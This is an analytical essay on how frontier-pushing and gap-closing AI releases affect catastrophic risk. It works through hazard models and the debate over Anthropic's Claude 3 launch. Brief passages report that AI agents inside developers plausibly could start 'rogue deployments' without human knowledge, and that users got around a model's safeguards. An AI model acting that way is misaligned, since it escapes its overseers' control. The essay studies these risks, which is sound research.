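# Frontier-Pushing and Gap-Closing AI Releases: How Each Affects Catastrophic Risk

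## What separates a frontier-pushing release from a gap-closing one?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new artificial intelligence (AI) models every few months. A frontier-pushing release can do things that no earlier model could, while a gap-closing release brings a company up to a level that a competitor has already reached. The difference matters to people who study catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A frontier-pushing release may introduce a dangerous ability sooner than it would otherwise have appeared. A gap-closing release introduces no new ability, but it gives the leading company a closer competitor and makes an existing ability available to more people. Observers have disagreed about which description fits particular models, including Anthropic's Claude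 3, released in March 2024.

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A frontier-pushing release raises the frontier, while a gap-closing release brings a follower closer to it without raising it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the same idea in a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, where each firm's capability is a single number, the frontier is the larger number, and the gap is the difference between them.

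With more than two developers, the lead is the distance between the first and the second. It can be a number of points on some scale or the number of months the second developer needs to reach the first one's present level. If the second developer gains 5 points a month, a 10-point lead equals two months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that since January 2026 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months.

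### An example with three developers

Suppose developer A is at 100, B at 90 and C at 70. The table shows four possible next releases, each starting from these positions.

| Release | Frontier | Lead | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 10 | A |
| A releases 110 | 110 | 20 | A |
| B releases 100 | 100 | 0 | A and B tie |
| B releases 105 | 105 | 5 | B |
| C releases 88 | 100 | 10 | A |

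In a clear case of frontier-pushing, A releases a model at 110, which raises the frontier from 100 and doubles A's lead over B from 10 to 20. In a clear case of gap-closing, B releases a model at 100, which leaves the frontier unchanged and eliminates A's lead.

B's release of 105 does both. The first 10 of B's 15 points close the gap and the last 5 push the frontier, so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 5 and passes to B. Real releases often do both too. Epoch AI tracks record holders on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI had held the record since April 2025. That November, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 against 150.3 for OpenAI's best model. The release closed Google DeepMind's gap and moved the frontier by almost 3 points. OpenAI took the record back in December.

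C's release, at 88 points, raises the number of competitors within 12 points of A from one to two. It changes neither the frontier nor the lead, so someone who watched only those two numbers would miss it.

Whether a release pushes the frontier can depend on which measure of capability is used. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a test of specialist professional work, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 at business workflows in the results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even on a single measure, small gains can be hard to tell from noise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro, 151.3 to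 155.1, overlaps with the previous record holder's.

### What would have happened anyway

The difference a release makes depends on its counterfactual advance, which is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without the release. The number of points by which the release raises the frontier is a poor measure of this. Consider B's release of 105, for example. If A would have released a model at 105 one month later anyway, B advanced the frontier by one month. If nobody else would have reached 105 for a year, B advanced it by twelve months. A jump of 20 points can have a smaller counterfactual advance than a jump of 5, if a competitor was about to make the larger jump and nobody was about to make the smaller one.

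By the same test, a release can produce an advance even if it doesn't move the frontier on the day it comes out. Suppose B releases a model with a capability of 100, which only matches A's, and A had planned to release a model at 110 in December. If A responds by moving that release to October, a capability of 110 arrives two months early because of B's release. If A responds by taking longer over its next model, the advance is negative.

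Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Outsiders rarely know a competitor's schedule, and the competitor's own managers may not know what they would have done under less pressure. Any figure for the counterfactual advance is therefore an estimate, and people who agree on every benchmark score can still disagree about it.

### How a release changes the risk

Risk from a dangerous technology builds up over time, so it helps to express it as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Fudenberg and Koh use the continuous version of this calculation, in which the probability of reaching time t without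 catastrophe is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds), where λ(s) is the hazard at time s.

In their model, the hazard depends on how far the frontier is above a safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) or the preparedness of institutions, and it rises at a steady pace. The hazard is zero while the frontier is below the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and either grows or stays the same as the distance widens. If the threshold in the example is 95, the frontier starts 5 points above it. A's release of 110 raises the distance to 15, while B's release of 100 leaves it at 5. On these assumptions, a gap-closing release does not change the hazard on the day it comes out, and can change it later only by affecting what the developers do next.

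The arrival effect is the change in risk from dangerous capabilities arriving earlier or later. If a model at 110 could help a terrorist group design a pathogen, and it arrives two months early, safety researchers and governments have two fewer months to prepare. A frontier-pushing release has this effect directly, in proportion to its counterfactual advance. A gap-closing release has it only through other developers' reactions, as when A moved its December release to October.

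Those reactions can also alter how careful developers are. The race effect is the change in risk that comes from rivals altering their speed or care in response to a release. A company that wants to ship sooner can save time by testing less before release. Either kind of release may provoke this, since A may hurry because B has drawn level, or B because A has jumped to 110. But B, now 20 points behind, may instead stop trying to catch up, or A may use its longer lead to test more thoroughly. The definitions therefore don't determine whether the race effect raises or lowers risk, and any claim about it has to rest on incentives and on evidence about how developers behave.

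The spread effect is the change in risk when more developers or users have a dangerous capability. Suppose the dangerous ability appears at 85 instead of 110. Before C's release, A and B had it. After C releases its model at 88, three companies' safeguards might fail, someone might steal any of three sets of model parameters, and C's customers have access too. If C publishes its parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Gap-closing releases produce most of this effect because, by definition, they give an existing capability to another developer. A frontier-pushing release gives a new capability to its first developer and the users that developer admits.

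Fudenberg and Koh's hazard leaves out the spread effect. It depends only on the highest capability, so two firms at 100 produce the same hazard as one. That simplification is reasonable for an accident with the most advanced system, but it fits misuse badly, because the risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access.

### Public and internal frontiers

In practice, a developer's own staff start using a model before outsiders get access, whereas the example assumed that each developer releases a model as soon as it has one. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had the model for six of those months, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). OpenAI kept o1,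 a model that reasons step by step before answering, secret for about ten months.

There are therefore two frontiers. The public frontier is the best capability that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the best that any developer has in-house. Training a better model advances the internal frontier, but the public frontier advances only when such a model is released. GPT-5 set a public record on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. OpenAI already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that this model's release was still months away.

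A release can push the public frontier while only closing a gap to the internal one. Suppose developer A has released a model that scores 100 and has an unreleased model that scores 110, while developer B's best model scores 90. If B then releases a model that scores 105, the public frontier rises by 5 points, but the internal frontier stays at 110 and B's gap to A shrinks from 20 points to 5. If A then releases its 110 model, the public frontier rises by another 5 points and the internal frontier doesn't change.

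Something like that last step happened in 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because it judged the model too dangerous. On June 9 it released a model of that class to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The accompanying system card, the document in which a developer sets out its tests of a model, describes a newer model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The release raised the public frontier towards a level that Anthropic's own staff already had, but the general public gained much less new capability in the blocked areas than in ordinary work.

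Whether the public or the internal frontier matters more depends on the danger. Outsiders can misuse only the systems they can reach, so unless systems are stolen, misuse mostly follows the public frontier. Accidents inside a company can happen as soon as staff start using a system. Early in 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. If that is right, part of the arrival effect comes before any release.

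Developers also use internal models to help build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. The paper counts a model as internally deployed whenever a developer uses it for tasks such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its models in-house affects which products appear later and when. A developer could therefore make the next capability arrive sooner without ever releasing its best model.

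Rivals, by contrast, can react only to what they see or hear about. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a version of their model where each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag before deployment. Two firms are advancing only as fast as the safety threshold rises, and one secretly accelerates. If the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months' work at top speed before its rival can notice. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden capabilities create no risk until deployment, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found.

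The distance between the public frontier and the internal one may be about to grow. Buck and Anders think that competition has pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them, but that a company well ahead of the others would face less of this pressure. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only 20 percent expected public release, though the sample is small. If the public frontier did trail further behind, it would be a poorer guide to what developers can already do.

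OpenAI has partly disclosed its internal frontier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's internal measurements of perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models. The data cover 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots an internal OpenAI model separately from the rest. However, the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures cannot show where any other developer stands. Until several companies publish results on a common test, outsiders will mostly have to classify releases by the public frontier.

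## How did the distinction become a dispute about Anthropic?

Several researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. They meant to build the same kind of large language model as the company they had left, so they had to explain why people who feared advanced AI should be developing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) answers that useful safety research needs access to frontier systems. The most serious problems may arise only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

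The essay concedes that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, yet a company that was too cautious would be studying systems far behind the best ones. The essay offers no rule for settling such cases, but it describes one decision. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and believed it was ahead of the public state of the art. The company used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once public models had narrowed the gap.

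Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reason more directly in a podcast interview in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company had feared that a release would start an arms race, and he called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive". The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. Holding Claude back delayed the first chatbot of this kind by at most six to nine months, the time between the end of its training and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The actual delay would have been shorter, because Anthropic would have needed part of that time to prepare a product.

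Holding a model back also works only if rivals don't hear about it. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one commenter speculated, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another commenter replied by ranking choices from least to most likely to speed up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, demonstrating it in public, and selling it. By that ranking, Anthropic showed restraint even if OpenAI did hear about Claude. The same commenter held OpenAI responsible for the excitement that followed ChatGPT.

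Others objected to Anthropic deploying Claude at all. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader asked what public deployment could achieve besides intensifying the arms race, and said that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, the company should say so. Someone replied that Anthropic first deployed Claude, on a limited basis, about two months after its biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested. The timing suggests that Anthropic needed money, but it doesn't show that this was the motive.

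### What people thought Anthropic had promised

*Core views* says that Anthropic does not wish to advance the rate of AI progress, but it does not say that the company will never release the best model available. Many people who followed AI safety still believed that Anthropic had such a policy, mostly because of private conversations.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled that Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, said he came away from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research but give outsiders access only to second-best models, catching up after another company released something better. A LessWrong user reported that an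 Anthropic employee gave a similar account in early 2023, saying the company wanted to be near the front of the field but not in the lead.

These are recollections of what people understood. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an essay defending the company, summarised the evidence and noted that nobody could quote the senior staff who had supposedly created the impression. One person who later joined Anthropic never got that impression, and remembered a looser early strategy of advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work and thinking carefully about the timing of releases.

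Amodei's public remarks fit either account. In one interview he said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models much bigger than those of other organisations, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In another he said Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of late 2022, but had done a lot to stay on the frontier once the ecosystem had changed. "On the frontier" could mean level with the leader, slightly behind or slightly ahead.

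Anthropic told investors something more ambitious. Its pitch deck, which leaked in April 2023, described a planned model, "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. The deck predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Critics thought that this contradicted the private assurances. Gwern thought that both could be true, because a company can have the best model without selling it. If two companies held unreleased improvements in reserve, they could respond to a newcomer that spent $10 billion to overtake them by releasing the next version or cutting their prices, so few would try. On this view, Anthropic might push the internal frontier while only following the public one. Other commenters doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to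 sell a clearly better product than its main competitor.

### The launch of Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and described the largest of its three models, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence." It published a table in which Opus beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests. The most striking result was Opus's score of 50 to 59 percent, depending on the set-up, on GPQA, a set of science questions written so that a web search doesn't help much. People with doctorates score 65 to 75 percent on questions in their own fields.

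The comparison was less clear than the table suggested. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, had higher scores than those listed for GPT-4. One LessWrong commenter observed that Opus was not far ahead of the year-old original GPT-4, except on GPQA, and that it was behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On a separate set of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. But after using Opus for a full day, the same commenter found it noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, and concluded that it advanced the frontier "at least a little". Many programmers also came to prefer it.

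Claude 3 was therefore close to the border between closing a gap and pushing the frontier, and people classified it according to the evidence they trusted. One critic argued that Anthropic was at fault either way, because either Opus did not outperform its rivals and the launch claims were misleading, or it did and Anthropic had misled everyone who thought it would not push the frontier. A defender answered that the old impression had been about *meaningfully* advancing the frontier, and that a small improvement with enthusiastic marketing was consistent with that. This defence depends on OpenAI judging the release by its test scores. Another commenter pointed out that a rival may respond to the perception that it has fallen behind, regardless of the scores.

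One forum user then asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to this user, the company said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. Some Anthropic employees later told another commenter that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though the company might have prioritized it in practice a couple of years earlier.

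Critics' explanations range from listeners reading too much into a description of Anthropic's strategy at the time to Amodei being deliberately ambiguous. The public evidence cannot settle the matter, but the dates fit a change of strategy fairly well. Gwern's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei said that Anthropic had acted differently once the ecosystem changed. If the strategy did change, the remaining complaint is that Anthropic let investors and employees go on believing that the earlier one still applied. One commenter argued that breaking a deployment commitment would be serious even if nobody could show that the release had increased risk, because outsiders rely on such commitments to judge a company.

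The clearest sign of a new strategy came six months before the launch, in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires stronger safeguards for developing and deploying more dangerous models. Under the policy, Anthropic assesses the harm a model could do compared with a world without other advanced AI systems. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it bars Anthropic from excusing a dangerous release by pointing out that a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

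This rule and the one Gwern remembered would often give opposite answers. If Anthropic had a model that beat every rival but could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, the Responsible Scaling Policy would allow its release, but the second-best rule would forbid it because of how competitors might react. If a rival had already released a model that could help design a pathogen, and Anthropic had an equally capable model without adequate safeguards, the second-best rule would allow Anthropic to release it because the frontier would not move. The Responsible Scaling Policy would not allow that release. The second-best rule addresses the arrival and race effects, while the scaling policy addresses the harm that Anthropic's own model could do, including the spread effect when a second company offers a dangerous capability. A company could adopt both rules, but Anthropic's published policy does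 not include the second-best rule.

### Riggs on "race dynamics"

Many critics said that Claude 3 was "bad for race dynamics". Logan Riggs (2024) tried to establish what this meant in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?* The usual story is that each better model pushes other companies to pursue capability at the expense of safety, until one of them builds something it cannot control. Riggs pointed out that "at the expense of safety" could mean that a company does less testing before it releases a model, or that it moves staff and computing power from safety research to capabilities research.

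Take testing first. Suppose that because of Claude 3, OpenAI releases its next model three months earlier than planned. Those three months have to come from somewhere, and Riggs considered four possibilities:

- pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text;
- post-training, which uses human ratings and similar methods to turn the result into a useful assistant;
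- safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
- product development and trials with users.

OpenAI would need a model better than Claude 3, so it could hardly save time on either kind of training. To move faster, it would have to cut safety testing or product work. Cutting the testing of GPT-5 would matter directly only if GPT-5 itself could cause a catastrophe, which most people doubted. The more plausible danger was that OpenAI might get used to testing less and later release a dangerous model that proper testing would have caught. Riggs also thought a poorly tested model might instead embarrass its maker, as the Sydney chatbot had embarrassed Microsoft in 2023, and the backlash might lead to more testing of the next one.

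The argument assumes that the developer has no slack in its release schedule. In the discussion of Riggs's essay, someone imagined that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in February and waited until 14 March just to release it on Pi Day. Cutting such a wait by a month would not reduce testing, and it need not speed up research, because the researchers keep working in the meantime. It would bring the public frontier forward without changing the internal one. However, a commenter noted that how much testing a model needs before release is a matter of judgement, so a chief executive under pressure can decide that less is enough. People outside the company might not see a missed deadline or a cancelled test.

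Riggs distinguished between resources a company has already allocated and those it will allocate later. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and Riggs thought that outsiders would have heard if the company had taken it back. A company also can't easily turn safety researchers into capabilities researchers, because their skills and motives differ. If OpenAI needed more people quickly, it could take them from business products or from Sora, its video generator, with less risk of a public row. But nobody had yet assigned future hires and future computing power, and with a longer lead, OpenAI might have given more of them to safety. Riggs thought safety might have lost resources in this way, but attributed the loss to Google DeepMind's progress as well as Anthropic's.

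The size of the advance matters to both mechanisms. Claude 3 was only slightly better than models OpenAI already had on sale, so it gave OpenAI little reason to change its plans. Riggs thought that if Anthropic had instead released a model as good as whatever OpenAI expected to launch by January 2025, OpenAI might have re-evaluated its current plan a little. It might also have put a much larger share of future resources into capabilities and tried to hire away the Anthropic staff who knew how the model worked. Riggs had no data showing that managers react more strongly to larger advances, but the claim explains why someone could tolerate Claude 3 and still object to a release far beyond the frontier.

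Riggs treated the leakage of technical knowledge as a separate problem, because a rival that learns a useful method may progress faster without becoming less careful. Methods can leak through publications, through employees who talk or change jobs, and through the product itself. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for an outsider to work out a method. OpenAI's GPT models write text from left to right, so people were surprised when the company offered a version that could insert a passage in the middle of a document. An outside researcher soon guessed how OpenAI might have done it. If a developer moves the middle passage of each training document to the end, the model learns to write that passage after seeing the text on either side.

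Claude 3 could have helped OpenAI in this way only if it contained an advance that OpenAI still lacked a year after GPT-4 and that Google's earlier Gemini Ultra results had not already revealed. Riggs doubted that it did, and guessed that the release brought advanced AI forward by three months at worst. This guess had no calculation behind it and covered only the leakage of knowledge. Riggs also thought Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner. Overall, the essay leaned towards the view that the release had done no net harm, largely because of what Riggs believed about Anthropic.

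### Does it matter who makes the release?

If Anthropic's presence near the frontier makes other companies more careful, the benefit might outweigh the harm from a closer race. Amodei calls this effect a "race to the top". A company that sells competitive models under visible safety rules pressures its rivals to adopt similar rules, and governments may later write them into law.

*Core views* did not explain how this would happen. In *Anthropic*, his critical notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak complained that it never discussed whether or why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. He also thought the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the company needed to explain how it would resist them.

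The Responsible Scaling Policy later provided some evidence on Matuschak's first question. OpenAI published its comparable Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Riggs doubted that OpenAI would have written such a policy if Anthropic had not existed. But the organisation now called METR had developed the idea and may have influenced OpenAI independently. Without one, OpenAI might also have spent the same effort on other safety work. The order of publication is consistent with companies copying one another, but it can't show how much any of them would have done alone.

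Anthropic's best-known success in setting a norm is also weaker evidence for pushing the frontier than for staying near it. When Anthropic published its policy, its best public model was Claude 2, which Gwern judged substantially weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI, the first to imitate the policy, published its framework three months before Anthropic claimed the lead with Claude 3. A defender of the Claude 3 release could reply that a company that never leads will run short of customers and investors, and so lose its influence. Riggs made a version of this argument, expecting Anthropic to spend much of any extra money on evaluations and other safety work. The argument is plausible, but it supports almost any release that makes money.

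Copying a framework does not necessarily make a company safer. Some critics of responsible scaling policies object to the name because it implies that a developer can keep scaling up its models responsibly. Others criticize vague terms. Under Anthropic's early policy, when a test showed that a model had reached a danger threshold, one of the first steps was to analyze whether the test had been too conservative, and the policy did not say who would do this. Rivals may also copy a company that weakens its own rules, as critics accused Anthropic of doing around the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Riggs acknowledged that Anthropic's influence could give the whole industry a false sense of security if the safety methods it promotes do not work on much more capable systems.

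Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, makes a broader case against Anthropic, arguing that its founders were speeding up AI long before Claude 3. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose reporting Ellen relies on, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3 anyway, which Ellen says Amodei had not intended. This was an early trial of the strategy that Gwern later attributed to Anthropic, and it failed because the people who wanted to hold the model back did not control the decision. Anthropic's leaders control their own releases, although they depend on investors to fund the training of each new model.

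Ellen's estimate of the damage is much larger than Riggs's. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its executives refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited. The two estimates need not conflict, since they concern different events. On Ellen's account, nobody else was close to training a model on the scale of GPT-3 in 2020, so without OpenAI such a model would have come much later. By March 2024, OpenAI and Google both had models roughly as good as Claude 3, so Anthropic's release could not have sped up progress nearly as much.

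Ellen lists capabilities that Anthropic offered before its competitors, including a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once (July 2023) and a system that operated a computer's web browser (October 2024). He concedes that none was a major advance beyond the state of the art, and that one could argue Anthropic had kept to its original approach. He objects that being less reckless than OpenAI is still reckless. Ellen describes his critique as deliberately one-sided, and it rests on his belief that nobody will ever be able to control fully autonomous AI well enough to make it safe. Someone who shares that belief would think no safety framework could compensate for even a small acceleration in AI development, while someone who considers the problem difficult but solvable might think a more careful leader could make a real difference.

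Advocates of a pause in AI development argue from similar premises, though some accept that Anthropic may need to keep competing. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that if controlling advanced AI is very hard, Anthropic's systems are as likely to kill everyone as anyone else's, because staying competitive forces careful people to make the same decisions as careless ones. This commenter still wanted Anthropic to compete, but also to call on governments to impose a worldwide pause, seek agreements with other labs to slow down, and warn the public about the automation of office work. Another forum user replied that loud support for a pause is a poor way to attract investment. That may be true, but it also illustrates the pressure Matuschak described.

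Part of this disagreement is about where Anthropic's funding would otherwise have gone. One LessWrong commenter's median guess was that if a dollar spent by an average frontier company does 100 units of harm, a dollar spent by Anthropic does 75. If so, each dollar Anthropic diverts from an average frontier company prevents 25 units of harm, while each dollar that would otherwise have stayed out of AI adds 75. Anthropic's funding would then reduce harm overall only if more than three-quarters of it would have gone to other frontier companies anyway. The numbers are guesses, but someone who accepts them could consider Anthropic the best of the leading developers and still wish it did not exist.

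People disagreed about that fraction too. One commenter doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. Another thought that venture capitalists would have backed some other AI start-up less interested in safety, and that Google would have spent the money on its own models. *Anthropic AI made the right call* adds that closer competition cuts the profits investors can expect from AI. None of them had figures showing where the money would have gone.

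### Anthropic's position by 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was no longer trying to stay behind its rivals. Its models regularly reached the top of public rankings, and when it withheld Mythos from general release, Anthropic said the model was too dangerous. This reasoning matches its scaling policy, under which the company considers what a model could do in the wrong hands and whether its safeguards would prevent it, but not how far the model is from OpenAI's best system.

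Such a test depends on the safeguards working. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* considers the cautious introduction of Mythos and Fable justified, but reports that users apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its public release. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. When safeguards fail on a frontier-pushing model, outsiders gain a dangerous capability that no competitor had yet offered. Under the second-best rule, a similar capability would already have been available elsewhere.

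In the February 2026 interview, Amodei still presented the decision to withhold Claude in 2022 as a sacrifice made to avoid an arms race. Anthropic had held back alone, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before the end of that year. But in the same month as the interview, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy to make any pause depend partly on its lead over competitors, and in September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on pacing frontier development.

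## How much risk does earlier arrival add?

If a dangerous capability arrives a month early, everyone preparing for it loses up to a month. Suppose a model that can help someone design a pathogen appears in April instead of May. Safety researchers have had one less month to find ways to make such a model refuse to help. Evaluators may not have finished a test that would reveal the ability before release. Health agencies have installed fewer wastewater monitors to give early warning of an outbreak, and a law that takes effect in May does not yet apply.

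If AI arrives a month earlier, the world may lose less than a month of preparation. The pace of lawmaking and vaccine factory construction mostly doesn't depend on how fast AI develops. But researchers can study a dangerous ability better once models begin to show it, and governments may spend more on defences after a worrying release. The more preparation speeds up along with AI, the less of it is lost to a month of earlier arrival. Fudenberg and Koh assume the most pessimistic case, in which the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do.

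### A worked example

Suppose the cumulative hazard of a capability, meaning the sum of its monthly hazards over the period in which it is dangerous, is 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−0.2) = 18.1 percent. Suppose also that each extra month of preparation cuts the cumulative hazard by 3 percent. If the capability arrives one month early, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.2 / 0.97 = 0.206 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 18.6 percent, an increase of about half a percentage point. If it arrives three months early, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.2 / 0.97³ = 0.219 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 19.7 percent, a little over 1.5 points above the original 18.1 percent.

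The value of a month is the cumulative hazard that one more month of preparation would remove, which is 0.006 in this example. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets 0.083 for companies racing at full speed, but in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

Nobody has measured the 3 percent figure, and the added risk is almost proportional to it. The table shows results for different effects of an extra month of preparation, with the starting hazard fixed at 0.2.

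| Effect of each extra month on cumulative hazard | Added risk, one month early | Added risk, three months early |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 10 percent | 1.80 points | 5.87 points |
| Cuts it by 3 percent | 0.50 points | 1.55 points |
| Cuts it by 1 percent | 0.17 points | 0.50 points |
| No effect | 0 | 0 |
| Raises it by 1 percent | −0.16 points | −0.48 points |

Published guesses cover most of this range. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a 50 percent risk if someone built a superhuman AI immediately, and guesses that each year of research on controlling it would remove about 1 percentage point. That would cut the cumulative hazard by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, arrival one month early would add only 0.04 percentage points in the worked example. Gan assumes much faster progress, with a year of safety research cutting the hazard at every later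 level of capability by 64 percent. He chose this rate, rather than measuring it, so that his model would reproduce another group's judgement about the benefits of regulation.

The added risk also depends on the starting hazard. With the same 3 percent, arrival one month early adds 0.06 percentage points if the cumulative hazard is 0.02, and 1.1 points if it is 1 (a 63 percent chance of catastrophe). Above a hazard of 1, the increase gets smaller because there is less chance of survival left to lose. Two people who agree about how useful a month of safety research is can therefore disagree by a factor of almost 20 about how much risk losing it adds.

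### How far does one release move later dates?

The worked example takes the number of months as given, but a release that brings one capability forward may not bring later ones forward. Suppose A releases a model in January that its rivals would have matched in April, and everyone's next models still come out on schedule. The release raises the frontier for three months and makes no difference after that.

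*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a rule for such a brief advance, assuming that risk depends on the current level of technology. The added risk is the difference between the hazards at the higher and lower levels, multiplied by how long the advance lasts. If the hazard is 0.5 percent a month with A's new model and 0.3 percent without it, a three-month advance adds 0.006 to the cumulative hazard. One lost month of preparation happens to add the same amount in the worked example.

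A lasting advance is more serious because it also brings forward later models, some of which may be much more dangerous. For example, a release that attracts customers can lead investors to fund more chips and researchers, which speeds up the next models too. The size of this effect depends on whether the money would have gone into AI anyway and on how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks. In Gan's model, a company has to quadruple its research compute to double the pace of progress.

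A release can also speed up competitors by proving that a method works, since they can then abandon less promising ideas and copy it. This saves them at most the time they would have needed to find the method themselves, which may be weeks if several teams are already trying it, or years if nobody else believes in it. This is one reason Riggs's estimate for Claude 3 was so much smaller than Ellen's for OpenAI.

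The advance might also last because the model speeds up AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of feedback loops. In one loop, better models make research more productive, which in turn leads to better models. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

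Suppose that a 1 percent better model makes research 0.8 percent more productive, and that 1 percent more productive research makes the next model 0.5 percent better. The product of those two figures is 0.4. If a release improves the current generation of models by 10 percent, the next generation is 4 percent better than it would have been, the one after that is 1.6 percent better, and the advance soon fades. If the product were 1.2, the gains would be 12 percent and then 14.4 percent, and the effect of one release would grow with each generation.

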